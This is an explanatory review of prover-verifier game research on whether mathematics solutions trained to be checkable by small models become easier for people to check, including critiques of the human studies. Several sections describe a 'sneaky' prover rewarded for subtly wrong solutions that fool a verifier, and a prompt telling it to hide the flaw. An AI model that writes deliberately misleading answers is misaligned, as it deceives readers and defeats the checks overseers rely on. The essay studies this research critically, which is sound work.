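# Whether answers trained to be checkable by small models are easier for people to check

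## What does it mean for an answer to be legible to a model, and to a person?

In AI research, an answer is *legible* to a reader who can tell, by reading it, whether it is correct. An answer that is legible to a person need not be legible to an AI system, or the reverse. Much of the interest in how the two kinds of legibility are connected comes from an OpenAI experiment. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a strong model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could check. They reported that people given 45 seconds per solution also checked the solutions more accurately as the training went on.

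The models here are language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and then produce text of their own. Developers build them in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples and takes a great deal of computing power, which researchers often use as a rough measure of a model's strength. Later, in reinforcement learning, the training procedure rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, which makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those that earned reward. Models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. A solution is those steps together with the final answer.

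In mathematics, the reward can be based on the final answer alone, because a simple program can compare it with the known one. Such a reward doesn't train the model to write steps that a reader can follow. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model this way, its solutions grew longer, worked each question in several ways and became largely unintelligible, while still arriving at the right number.

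An answer can also be too difficult for its readers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, until then the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had produced it with the company's model Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that there is no paper for people to read. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day after its release, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, still calls it "basically incomprehensible". Mathematicians can therefore be sure of the theorem without being able to follow the argument.

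That option is available only when someone can put the whole answer into a formal language. Nobody can do that for a diagnosis or a reading of case law, so someone has to read the justification and decide whether to believe it. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Justified or Just Convincing?* that people already treat model-written justifications as evidence in medicine and law.

Legibility is a narrower aim than understanding the model. A legible solution only has to let a reader see whether it is right, and need not reflect how the model reached it. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish this from explainability, where the goal is to describe how the model reasoned, whether or not the reasoning was correct.

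### Checkability training

The method grew out of *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a game between a powerful, untrusted *prover* and a weaker, trusted *verifier*. In one task, the verifier has to decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover always tries to get a yes, and it learns to send a pair of coordinates. The verifier checks that spot and finds the plus if there is one. If there isn't, the prover can only point to the most plus-like patch, which the verifier checks and rejects.

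Ideally, a verifier of this kind is *complete*, meaning some prover can always convince it of a true answer, and *sound*, meaning no prover can convince it of a false one. Neither people nor neural networks meet that standard on ordinary text, so Kirchner and colleagues settled for a helpful prover that is usually right and usually convinces the verifier, and a verifier that seldom accepts wrong solutions written to fool it.

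Their prover and verifier were both language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. In the paper's main run, the verifier was pre-trained with about a thousandth of the computation used for the prover. The problems were grade-school word problems with known answers, and the two models trained on separate sets of them.

Each training round starts with the verifier, which learns to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each from the prover. The prover then trains against that verifier in two randomly assigned roles. The *helpful* prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the *sneaky* prover earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. The same network plays both roles, but in the sneaky role it also gets an instruction to include a subtle flaw. The new solutions, including the wrong ones that fooled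 the verifier, go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same errors should not fool it again. Both models then restart from their original state, and only the verifier's data changes.

OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), gives an example of the text this produces. In the problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly calculates that Shawna is 9, but then writes that 5 times 9 is 36. By round 3, it multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. Every multiplication in the later version is right, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss the error and has to reread the problem to find it.

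This kind of training left the helpful prover less accurate than a prover rewarded only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* describes one attempt to avoid this loss by training one model only to solve problems and a second to translate the first model's finished solutions into a form that others can check.

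Kirchner and colleagues give three reasons for using a small model as the verifier instead of a person. Models already help to judge other models' outputs, and this scales better than relying on people alone. Researchers can also vary the gap in strength between prover and verifier and measure the effect on legibility, which they cannot easily do with human readers. Finally, where people can give only limited feedback on advanced systems, making outputs verifiable by weaker models may also make them somewhat more legible to people. Only this last reason depends on a connection between what is legible to a small model and what is legible to a person. OpenAI considers it a significant advantage that the method relies less on human judgements of legibility, but this benefits human readers only if that connection exists.

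### Legibility as a measurement

Testing for such a connection takes a number that means the same thing for a model and for a person. A checker, of either kind, goes through a set of solutions and accepts or rejects each one. The acceptance rate is the share of correct solutions that the checker accepts. The false acceptance rate is the share of incorrect solutions that the checker accepts. Balanced accuracy puts the two together:

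balanced accuracy = (acceptance rate on correct solutions + 1 − false acceptance rate) ÷ 2

A checker who tosses a coin or accepts every answer scores 50% on this measure. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is easier to inflate. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 90% of questions correctly. A checker who accepts all its answers without reading them is 90% accurate but catches no errors.

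Balanced accuracy can still hide a good deal. Take two checkers, with invented numbers, who each judge 100 correct and 100 incorrect solutions.

| Invented example | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted, of 100 | 95 | 65 |
| Incorrect solutions accepted, of 100 | 35 | 5 |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 80% |

People who worry most about missed errors will want the strict checker, who passes a seventh as many wrong solutions, while those who lose out when good work is discarded will prefer the lenient one. Suppose both now check 1,000 solutions, 900 of them correct, with the same error rates as before. The lenient checker judges 920 correctly and the strict one 680, so the lenient checker looks far better on accuracy despite passing 35 wrong solutions, compared with the strict checker's 5.

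Something similar happens with real model checkers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports how often a critic, a model that comments on another model's answer, endorsed right and wrong answers. With a pair of Claude Opus models, on puzzles where the solver has to infer a rule from worked examples, the critic endorsed 97% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. With a pair of Qwen models, on programming-contest problems, it endorsed 84% of right answers and 37% of wrong ones. Balanced accuracy is about 73% in both cases. In all five pairings the study lists, critics wrongly endorsed more answers than they wrongly rejected, which is a reason to report the false acceptance rate separately.

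A checker's score also depends on more than the text. Some answers are easy to check without any reasoning attached, and some checkers could have solved the problem themselves. Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the model's written reasoning. The drop and the study are both small, but the 80.9% clearly does not measure how much the reasoning helped. A change in score is evidence about legibility when the checkers and the kind of problem stay the same and the writing changes. Kirchner and colleagues aimed for this comparison in their main study, where each person judged a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from different stages of training.

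They also say that accuracy under a time limit is only one of many ways to measure legibility to people. For code, others have looked at whether a reader can trace what a program does, find its bugs or summarise its purpose. A reader might do well on one of these tasks and badly on another.

### What "transfer" can mean

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that legibility to smaller models "seems to transfer" to people. "Transfer" can refer to at least three different claims.

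*Helpful transfer* is the claim that as the helpful prover's solutions become easier for the verifier to judge, they also become easier for people to judge. The claim is about averages over rounds of training. For the training to achieve the goal of giving people answers they can check, this claim has to be true. The evidence for it comes from the main study, in which 75 people checked solutions, and their accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose over the rounds.

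*Sneaky transfer* is the claim that wrong solutions which fool the verifier also fool people. The evidence is an earlier pilot study with 10 checkers, whose accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds. The paper describes this study as potentially flawed. Helpful transfer could hold without sneaky transfer, because training might teach the prover to lay out its steps clearly, which would help any reader, while the sneaky prover exploited quirks of the verifier that no person shares. Sneaky transfer could also hold without helpful transfer, if people fell for increasingly subtle flaws but gained nothing from the helpful prover's style.

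It is not obvious whether sneaky transfer is desirable. If the tricks that work on the verifier also work on people, the verifier probably shares some human weaknesses, which makes it a better stand-in for a human reader. Teaching it to resist those tricks would then push the prover to drop habits that mislead people. If the tricks worked only on the verifier, the training would address faults that human readers do not have. But sneaky transfer also means that the training has produced a system whose wrong solutions people accept, and that system is the helpful prover under a different instruction. Kirchner and colleagues suggest it could supply flawed examples for training models that criticise other models' work, but the same text would harm readers who did not know where it came from.

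If people became less accurate at judging sneaky solutions, that would not quite establish that they share the verifier's weaknesses, either. The solutions could become harder for both to check because they contain fewer mistakes, and one small flaw among otherwise sound steps is hard for anybody to find.

*Item-level agreement* is the claim that the same individual solutions are hard for both a small model and a person to check. Their average scores can rise together even if this claim is false. For example, the model might make mistakes on long sums, while the person might misread sentences. Training that reduced both kinds of error would raise both scores, but the model and the person would still misjudge different solutions.

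In Zhu and colleagues' study, model checkers and students were about equally accurate, but there is hardly any sign that they missed the same answers. Judging bare answers, with room to reason first, the models were right 85.0% of the time, and the students were right 83.6% of the time. Agreement between them was 0.481 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect. That is moderate agreement, but most of it comes from both groups being right most of the time. Half of the 40 answers were correct, so two checkers with these accuracies who made their mistakes independently, with no leaning toward yes or no, would agree on about 74% of the answers. That gives a kappa of roughly 0.47, almost the same as the published figure. The estimate is rough, since the published figure averages over three models and concerns answers without written solutions.

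If a developer wants the prover to write more readable solutions, legibility to the verifier and legibility to people need only move together on average. Using the verifier's score to predict which solutions will mislead a reader requires the two to agree on individual solutions.

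## Did people check the helpful prover's solutions more accurately as training went on?

In the main study, people's accuracy rose over the rounds of checkability training, and they needed less time to reach a correct verdict. But their accuracy rose only to about the level they had already reached on solutions from the starting model, before any reinforcement learning. Kirchner and colleagues write that the final helpful prover "matches the legibility of the initialization" while solving substantially more problems.

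### The study

The problems came from the test portion of GSM8K, the public collection of grade-school word problems that training also drew on. Kirchner and colleagues took solutions from several versions of the prover: the starting model, the helpful provers from the end of each round, and the provers after 3,000 and 7,000 steps of correctness-only training, which rewards only a correct final answer. Each version supplied up to one correct and one incorrect solution per problem.

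The researchers randomly assigned these solutions to 75 contractors, giving each person a balanced mix of correct and incorrect ones from every version. The contractors had 45 seconds to mark each solution true or false. They worked for at most four hours, a cap meant to prevent learning and fatigue. The researchers paid them for completing the work and did not tell them whether their verdicts were right.

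Contractors were told not to use scratch paper, calculators, ChatGPT or the internet. They were also told to be lenient about language, focus on the mathematics, and guess from what they had read so far if time ran out. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four of the 75 contractors, who did no better than chance. The study collected 15,983 verdicts, a little over 200 per person.

This is a sound design for comparing versions of a prover. The same people judged every version without feedback, so practice is unlikely to explain a rise in accuracy from one round to the next. Practice is a bigger concern in the earlier pilot study, where contractors saw the rounds in order over a month.

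### What 45 seconds allows

In one of the tasks, a pink frog weighs 50 pounds, which is the same as a blue beetle and a green toad, 10 pounds less than a yellow snake and 20 pounds more than a red bird. The contractor has to judge a solution for the total weight of a 20-pound container with one of each animal inside.

The solution first works out that the bird weighs 30 pounds, the toad and beetle 50 each, and the snake 60. It then lists all five weights and adds them to the container's weight, rewriting the whole sum after each addition until it reaches the correct answer, 260. It also contains the statement that "the pink frog is a green toad", which a contractor who followed the instructions would not count against it.

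The question is 57 words long and the solution about 210, counting each number as a word. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute on average, with most between 175 and 300. At the average speed, a person would read about 180 words in 45 seconds and would still be on the list of animal weights, before the final addition, when the time ran out. Reading the whole task once would take 67 seconds at the average speed and 53 seconds at 300 words per minute. These speeds are for ordinary prose. Checking arithmetic is slower, although a practised checker can skip sentences that only repeat the question.

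Other tasks were probably much shorter. The problem about the age of Shawna's father and the helpful prover's round 5 solution total about 100 words, which an average reader would finish in 25 seconds. Readers of a task like that have time to go back over a step before the limit.

The time limit rarely lets people solve the problem independently. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), 14 people solved as many GSM8K problems as they could in 15 minutes and averaged 4.07, or about 3 minutes and 40 seconds per problem. The contractors in the main study had a fifth of that time, so they mostly had to rely on the written steps, as a test of legibility requires. The mathematics itself is easy enough for most adults. *GSM-Plus* (2024) reports a score of 96.77% for three screened annotators on a sample of GSM8K problems. The main study therefore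 measured how well people judge easy mathematics under time pressure.

### Accuracy and speed

The contractors could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the solutions came from the starting model. On solutions from correctness-only training, they became noticeably less accurate and slower. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other* misreported this as a comparison with solutions from the new method. The two comparisons would give similar results if the final helpful prover is as legible as the starting model, but OpenAI gives no figure for the comparison with the new method.

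The decline was steepest on problems the model could not reliably solve, where readers most need to be able to check the answer.

The contractors checked the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly over successive rounds. Kirchner and colleagues show these results only in plots. They measure speed by the average time contractors spent on solutions they labelled correctly, which excludes time spent on solutions they mislabelled.

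If accuracy climbed to the level of the starting model, it must have been lower in the early rounds. Since the prover restarts every round, the improvement probably came from the verifier. Rewards from an early verifier apparently made the prover's solutions harder for people to check, and rewards from a later verifier did so less. If so, reinforcement learning tends to reduce legibility, and a better verifier limits the loss.

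OpenAI's example about Shawna's father suggests how the solutions changed, though it is only one problem. The starting model's solution takes about 20 words. It gives Shawna's age as 3 squared, when it should multiply Aliya's age by three, and gets the right answer only because Aliya is 3. The round 1 solution takes about 90 words and twice cites "the problem description" as its source. The round 5 solution takes about 70 words, with a short sentence for each fact and each calculation.

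Part of the difference between the starting model and the later provers comes from their prompts. Kirchner and colleagues prompted the starting model with two worked examples, but they instructed the helpful prover to explain every step and maximise the user's understanding. Comparing the starting model with the final prover therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of that instruction. Comparisons between training rounds avoid this problem because the instruction stayed the same.

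### The accuracy given up

The legibility tax was large. OpenAI says its method achieved half the improvement that came from optimising for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* gives accuracy as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model. Together, these figures suggest that the starting model's accuracy was roughly 40%.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how people use the solutions. Suppose someone checks solutions to 1,000 problems and discards the ones that look wrong. The table uses the 60% and 80% figures and assumes that the checker misjudges 15% of the helpful prover's solutions (an invented figure) and twice that share of the other model's. It also assumes that the checker is equally likely to misjudge right and wrong solutions.

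| Of 1,000 problems | Final helpful prover | Correctness-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved correctly | 600 | 800 |
| Checker's error rate | 15% | 30% |
| Correct solutions accepted | 510 | 560 |
| Incorrect solutions accepted | 60 | 60 |

Whatever the starting error rate, the checker passes the same number of wrong solutions in both cases, because the stronger model makes half as many mistakes and the checker misses twice the share of them. The stronger model also produces more correct solutions that pass the check, as long as the checker's error rate on the helpful prover is below 20%. In this simple setting, the loss of accuracy can cancel the benefit of legibility. The benefit is clearer when a wrong solution is harmful enough that people will accept fewer answers in return for better checks, or when the model may be trying to mislead them.

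This loss of accuracy may be avoidable, however. Kirchner and colleagues suspect they overestimated it, because they made the prover use the same text both to work out the answer and to justify it. A model could instead reason freely first and write a legible justification afterwards. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* tests a version of this idea on much smaller models, pairing a solver with a translator that rewrites its solutions. The base model solved 9.6% of a set of grade-school problems, and training it only for correctness raised that to 57.0%. A prover trained by a method similar to that of Kirchner and colleagues reached only 22.3%, about a quarter of the improvement. When the translator rewrote the trained solver's solutions, accuracy stayed at 56.9%.

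The rewritten solutions generally became shorter and more structured as training went on, but no people checked them, so it is unknown whether that approach preserves legibility to people as well as accuracy. The paper suggests that another main cause of the accuracy loss in ordinary checkability training is that the prover has no room to reason before it begins its proof.

The main study also did not rule out a simpler alternative, which is to stop correctness-only training early. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped while the model was less accurate and its solutions were still more legible, but they did not know of a principled way to choose the stopping point. A fair test would compare how well people check solutions from the final helpful prover and from a correctness-only model with the same accuracy. If people did equally well on both, checkability training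 would have made solutions no easier for people to check than stopping early would.

### What counted as an error

Contractors had instructions to judge the solution as a whole, but Kirchner and colleagues defined a correct solution as one with the right final answer. A contractor who rejected a solution because of a bad step would have made an error by that definition if the final answer was right.

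Even on easy problems, a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a wrong step. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, asked people with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find the first wrong step in solutions from twelve models. Of 200 solutions to the easy GSM8K problems that had the right answer, 7 (3.5%) contained a wrong step. The share was 51.8% for right-answer solutions to olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection.

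A constant share of 3.5% would hardly matter here, since it would lower every version's scores by about the same small amount. But the share may depend on the training. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had people examine right-answer GSM8K solutions from ten models. Four of the models had been trained by reinforcement learning on final answers, and for three of those, 12% to 20% of the solutions contained a wrong step. For others, trained against a reward model that scores solutions much as the verifier does, the share was 3% to 6%. The estimates are noisy because the raters often disagreed.

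If the same pattern held in the main study, the scoring would have exaggerated the results. Half of all solutions had the right answer. If 16% of those from the correctness-only model and 4% of those from the helpful prover were flawed, and contractors rejected every flawed one, the scoring would lower human accuracy by 8 percentage points for the correctness-only model and 2 for the helpful prover. That would create a 6-point gap even if people judged both models' reasoning equally well. The real distortion is probably smaller, because contractors with 45 seconds would have missed many of the flaws.

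The rise over the rounds could have a similar cause. If later helpful provers less often reached right answers through bad steps, contractors would less often have been marked wrong for valid objections. The improved reasoning would have raised their scores even if they had become no better at telling good reasoning from bad.

Errors in the answer key are a smaller concern. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found pervasive errors in the reference answers of popular benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* A wrong reference answer makes a careful checker look mistaken, but this happens with every version of the prover that attempted the problem.

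The choice of problems could matter more. In each round, about a third of the problems had only correct or only incorrect solutions among 128 attempts. Kirchner and colleagues excluded these problems because they needed one solution of each kind. They do not specify whether they dropped such a problem only for the version concerned or from the whole study.

If they dropped the problem only for that version, contractors judged different versions on different problems. A stronger model solves more of the easy problems every time, so those drop out, and it starts to solve some hard ones occasionally, so those are added. The problems left for the strongest model would then be harder, probably for people too. This could explain some of the decline under correctness-only training. The helpful prover also grew stronger over the rounds, so people's accuracy on its solutions would have risen even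 though the problems got harder, and the true improvement in legibility would be larger than it looks.

Kirchner and colleagues grouped problems by how often the model solved them, but this does not remove the difference in difficulty. A problem that a strong model solves half the time is likely to be harder than one that a weak model solves half the time. Comparing versions of the model only on problems that all of them sometimes solve would remove that difference.

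Kirchner and colleagues also report only average accuracy for each version, not the false acceptance rate. Suppose that between the first and last rounds, acceptance of correct solutions rose from 70% to 90%, while the false acceptance rate rose from 30% to 35%. Average accuracy would rise from 70% to 77.5%, even though people accepted more incorrect solutions. A prover that learned to sound clear and confident in all its solutions could produce that result.

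People may not have caught more of the helpful prover's mistakes as training went on, because the training rewards solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and the remaining mistakes may be convincing too. Zheng and colleagues report accuracy on erroneous and correct solutions separately in their own tests of models. The same breakdown of the 15,983 human verdicts would show whether people caught more mistakes over time. Without that breakdown, the main study supports the claim that people made fewer errors overall, but not the claim that they accepted fewer wrong solutions.

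### How much of the trend could be chance

Kirchner and colleagues do not state how many verdicts each version received. If there were eight versions (the starting model, five rounds of helpful provers, and the two correctness-only versions) and the verdicts were spread evenly among them, each received about 2,000 verdicts. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is then 0.9 percentage points for one version and about 1.3 points for the difference between two, which gives the difference a 95% margin of roughly 2.5 points either way.

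That calculation treats the verdicts as independent, but they came from 71 people, some of whom were better checkers than others. With about 28 verdicts per person on each version, the usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (28 − 1) × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two verdicts by the same person. If ρ is 0.05, the standard error for one version grows from 0.9 to 1.4 points.

This affects comparisons between versions much less. Everyone judged every version, so a person who is generally good at the task raises every version's score, and the effect cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Variation in how people respond to a particular style of solution does not cancel. But even if the true difference between two versions varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin would grow only from 2.5 to about 2.7 points.

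It is also unlikely that a few odd solutions drove the results. According to Uesato and colleagues, the GSM8K test set contains 1,319 problems. If two thirds of them were usable and each supplied two solutions, each version had about 1,760 solutions for some 2,000 verdicts, so most solutions would have received just one. This spreads the test over a wide range of text, but we can hardly tell from the data which individual solutions mislead people in general.

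A near doubling of errors is well outside these margins unless people made very few errors to begin with. An overall rise of more than about 3 points across the rounds would be hard to attribute to the sample of people and solutions, but a difference of a point or two between neighbouring rounds could easily be chance. The same margin applies to the claim that the final helpful prover matches the starting model, so it could be a couple of points better or worse.

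None of this accounts for variation between training runs. All the helpful provers in the main study came from one sequence of rounds, with one pair of models and one set of problems. Reinforcement learning can produce different results from a different random starting state. Each round here also inherits the wrong solutions that earlier provers happened to find, so if an early prover found an unusual way to fool the verifier, it would affect every later round. Kirchner and colleagues also trained with verifiers of other sizes, but the main study did not include solutions from those runs. Having people check solutions from a second run would be more informative than collecting another 16,000 verdicts on the first.

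## Did the sneaky prover's wrong solutions fool people more often?

The only study that showed people sneaky solutions suggests that these fooled them more often as training went on, but fatigue among the checkers could explain the whole result. Kirchner and colleagues report that people's accuracy on these solutions was "comparatively high" at first and fell over the rounds of training. The data come from the pilot study, and the accuracies appear only in a plot. The main study can neither confirm nor contradict the result, because its wrong solutions were ordinary mistakes, not sneaky ones.

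### A month of checking in order

In the pilot study, ten contractors had one minute per solution. They worked through the solutions in order of round over a month, starting with round 0. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the data, and they call the study potentially flawed.

Practice and fatigue would distort the result in opposite directions. Practice would raise the contractors' accuracy in later rounds, so if they still did worse, the solutions must have become even harder to check than they appear from the scores. Fatigue could lower accuracy even if the solutions never changed. Suppose accuracy fell from 85% to 75% (invented figures). If practice raised accuracy by 5 points, harder solutions must have lowered it by 15. If fatigue from a month of the same task lowered it by 10 points, the later solutions were no harder.

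Fatigue is a particular worry with wrong solutions. A checker has to find the error to reject one for a good reason, and a tired checker who skims will often miss it and accept the solution. Skimming lowers scores on correct solutions much less, because they have no error to miss.

The fixed order could also have mattered in a way that Kirchner and colleagues do not mention. Contractors who spend their first weeks on obviously bad solutions may come to expect them, and then miss a single slip in a fluent solution that a fresh reader would have caught. If so, accuracy fell more for these ten people than it would have for others.

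Showing the solutions in random order, as in the main study, would have avoided these problems. Each contractor would have seen solutions from every round each week, so practice and fatigue would have affected all rounds about equally. The researchers could also have compared early and late verdicts on solutions from the same round to see whether the contractors were getting better or worse over the month.

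The pilot contractors also judged solutions from another training scheme, again in order, and their accuracy on those did not change significantly. This is a little evidence against fatigue, which should have lowered their accuracy on both schemes. But the comparison covers only three rounds, and a real improvement in the solutions could have hidden the effect of fatigue.

Ten people are also too few to measure a modest fall in accuracy. If the true change varied from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average change across ten people would have a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way, even with unlimited verdicts from each person. With the 71 people in the main study, the margin would be about 2.4 points.

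Another difficulty is that fewer than 10% of the sneaky prover's solutions had the right answer by the end of a round. Unless the researchers balanced right and wrong solutions in the set contractors judged, which they do not report doing, accuracy on that set is nearly the same as the share of solutions rejected. A contractor who rejected everything would have scored over 90%.

A score like that cannot separate skill at judging solutions from a general readiness to accept them. Contractors who became more lenient over the month would have accepted more wrong solutions in the later rounds, even if the flaws had not changed and they could still tell correct solutions from wrong ones as well as before. To check for this, the researchers would need the same people's verdicts on correct solutions from the same rounds.

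### From nonsense to a single wrong step

The sneaky prover's wrong solutions did change between rounds. In OpenAI's problem about the age of Shawna's father, the error was an incorrect multiplication in round 1 and a misread multiplier in round 3. Kirchner and colleagues publish further examples, all with high verifier scores.

In one problem from round 0, John takes three exams in three hours. The first lasts 45 minutes and the second twice as long, which leaves 45 minutes for the third. The sneaky prover added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. All three calculations are wrong, so anyone who checks even one will reject the solution.

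In a problem from round 3, Tom and Jerry split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. Paint costs $50 a gallon, and each gallon covers 400 square feet. The prover divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then rounded up to 4 gallons, explaining that nobody can buy part of a gallon, and charged each roommate $100 instead of $75. The rest of the solution follows correctly from the wrong division. A reader can catch the error by noticing that three gallons cover 1,200 square feet, but the sensible remark about rounding makes the step look careful.

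The change was uneven, though. Another example from late in round 3 is about a man who burns five logs a day from November 1 through February 28. The prover wrote that November has 11 days, subtracted 11 from 28 to get 14, and later divided 70 by 75 to get 16.67. The verifier also gave this solution a high score, and it is about as bad as the one from round 0.

In an even stranger solution from early in round 1, the prover had to work out how many of 120 glasses of lemonade are left after 60% of them are sold. It wrote several paragraphs on the meaning of the word "lemonade", the seller's state of mind and fate, and never reached the answer, 48. Hardly any adult would accept this, so the verifier at that stage had weaknesses that people do not share, which fits with people's high accuracy at the start. Once retraining had taught the verifier to reject such text, the prover had to make other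 kinds of error, some of which would also fool people.

The sneaky solutions also stopped being recognizable by their style. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to tell sneaky solutions from helpful ones. It was almost perfect by the end of the first round of training, but in the last round it did about as well as guessing. A reader who relied on a general impression of quality would presumably also have had trouble telling them apart.

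To measure how the flaws changed, the researchers had GPT-4 rate the validity of small portions of each solution. The average rating of the sneaky solutions rose over the rounds, but the rating of the worst portion stayed very low. The solutions therefore became sounder overall but still had at least one portion that GPT-4 could recognise as bad.

This supports the claim that the flaws became more localised, but an average can rise without the flaw becoming subtler. One worthless portion among three perfect ones gives an average of 0.75, and the same portion among nine perfect ones gives 0.9. The ratings are also weak evidence about people, because GPT-4 rated the solutions one portion at a time, while a person with one minute may skim past the flawed portion. And since GPT-4 kept finding the flaws, its ratings alone are no reason to think that a careful reader would miss them.

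Fewer flaws per solution could still be enough to lower human accuracy. If a reader has a 50% chance of noticing each false step, they will miss all the false steps one time in eight when a solution has three, and half the time when it has only one. It is therefore plausible that accuracy really fell in the pilot study, although the study cannot show by how much.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* reports a similar change with different models. In its setup, a sneaky model rewrites another model's solution so that it ends in a wrong answer. In the published example, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, for a total of 168. Before training, the sneaky model calculated 168, treated it as the second day's figure, added 42 again and answered 210. It ended by claiming that the verifier would be convinced. After eight rounds of training,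 it correctly calculated 42 books for the first day and 126 for the second, but gave 126 as the answer.

The honest rewrite from the same round contains the same two steps and also leaves out the final addition, but it ends with 168. To choose between the two texts, a reader has to go back to the question, see that it asks for the total, and do the last sum, because looking for a false calculation will not help.

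Missing steps may be hard to notice in general. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared how well people and models detected omissions, contradictions and fabrications planted in written reasoning. Omissions were the hardest for both to detect. If this holds for school mathematics, a prover rewarded for fooling a model could learn to make errors that are also hard for people to notice, without any training on human readers.

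### Training material or a trained deceiver

Kirchner and colleagues suggest training critics on the sneaky prover's solutions. Ordinary mistakes are often too easy to spot to be good practice, and paying experts to write harder ones is expensive.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) have since shown in *SPC* that a similar idea works. They trained a "sneaky generator" to turn a correct step of a solution into a wrong one, and a critic to catch the error. If the critic catches it, the critic earns a reward of 1 and the generator loses 1. If the critic misses it, the rewards are reversed.

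They also needed to check that the altered step was harmful. They had another model finish the solution many times from the original step and from the altered one, and kept the pair only if the model succeeded at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. During training, the critic's accuracy on the expert-marked solutions in ProcessBench rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar game for training a model that scores individual steps.

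These gains are for model critics. Human checkers might also benefit from practicing on sneaky solutions and then learning which solutions were wrong and why, but the pilot study did not test that.

The solutions are more useful for either purpose if their errors resemble the ones that checkers will meet. The error in the library example does, since the solver gave the same wrong answer, 126, before it had any training and without being asked to make a mistake. The solution in which November has 11 days seems to contain a less realistic error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of expert-checked solutions with known errors, suggest that flaws written by experts may cover kinds of error that adversarial training misses.

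A drawback of this training is that it rewards a model for misleading its reader. The prompt for the sneaky role presents the flaw as a study aid to help the user understand the problem. It also includes an instruction not to point the flaw out and a warning of negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious. The model therefore learns to deceive people when given a harmless-sounding reason. Wrong answers are an explicit goal here, whereas training on human approval can produce misleading text as a by-product.

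This does little harm in grade-school mathematics, since anyone can look up the answer. It would be more serious in medicine or law, where someone who controls the prompt of a released helpful prover might be able to switch it to the sneaky role.

Developers may be able to avoid this by training the helpful and sneaky provers as separate networks and releasing only the helpful one. Kirchner and colleagues used one network for both roles in their main training, though they also trained separate sneaky provers to test how robust their verifiers were. Separating the roles might even improve the helpful prover. They suspect that its accuracy dropped at the end of each round because it shared a network with the sneaky one.

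### What became of the caveat

Kirchner and colleagues give the warning about the pilot study beside the result and in an appendix, but in the abstract they say without qualification that human accuracy decreases on the sneaky prover's solutions. In the introduction, they present this result alongside the finding on helpful solutions, as if the two were equally good evidence of transfer.

In its announcement, OpenAI describes sneaky solutions that "initially confuse human evaluators" but does not mention the pilot study. "Initially" is puzzling, since people's accuracy was highest at the start.

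A blog review, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Output* (2024), presents the fall as an established finding and concludes that the training makes wrong reasoning "harder to fake". That is true for the verifier, which became harder to fool over the rounds, but if the pilot result is right, wrong reasoning came to fool people more easily.

Later papers tend to leave out the sneaky result, so the missing caveat has probably done little harm there. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, mention the helpful prover's accuracy, the verifier's robustness and the original paper's focus on legibility to humans. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite only the finding that the training makes solutions easier for people to check. Chen and colleagues cite the work for improving legibility while reducing performance. Recchia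 and colleagues describe the sneaky prover as a source of convincing wrong solutions, a description that does not depend on the human data.

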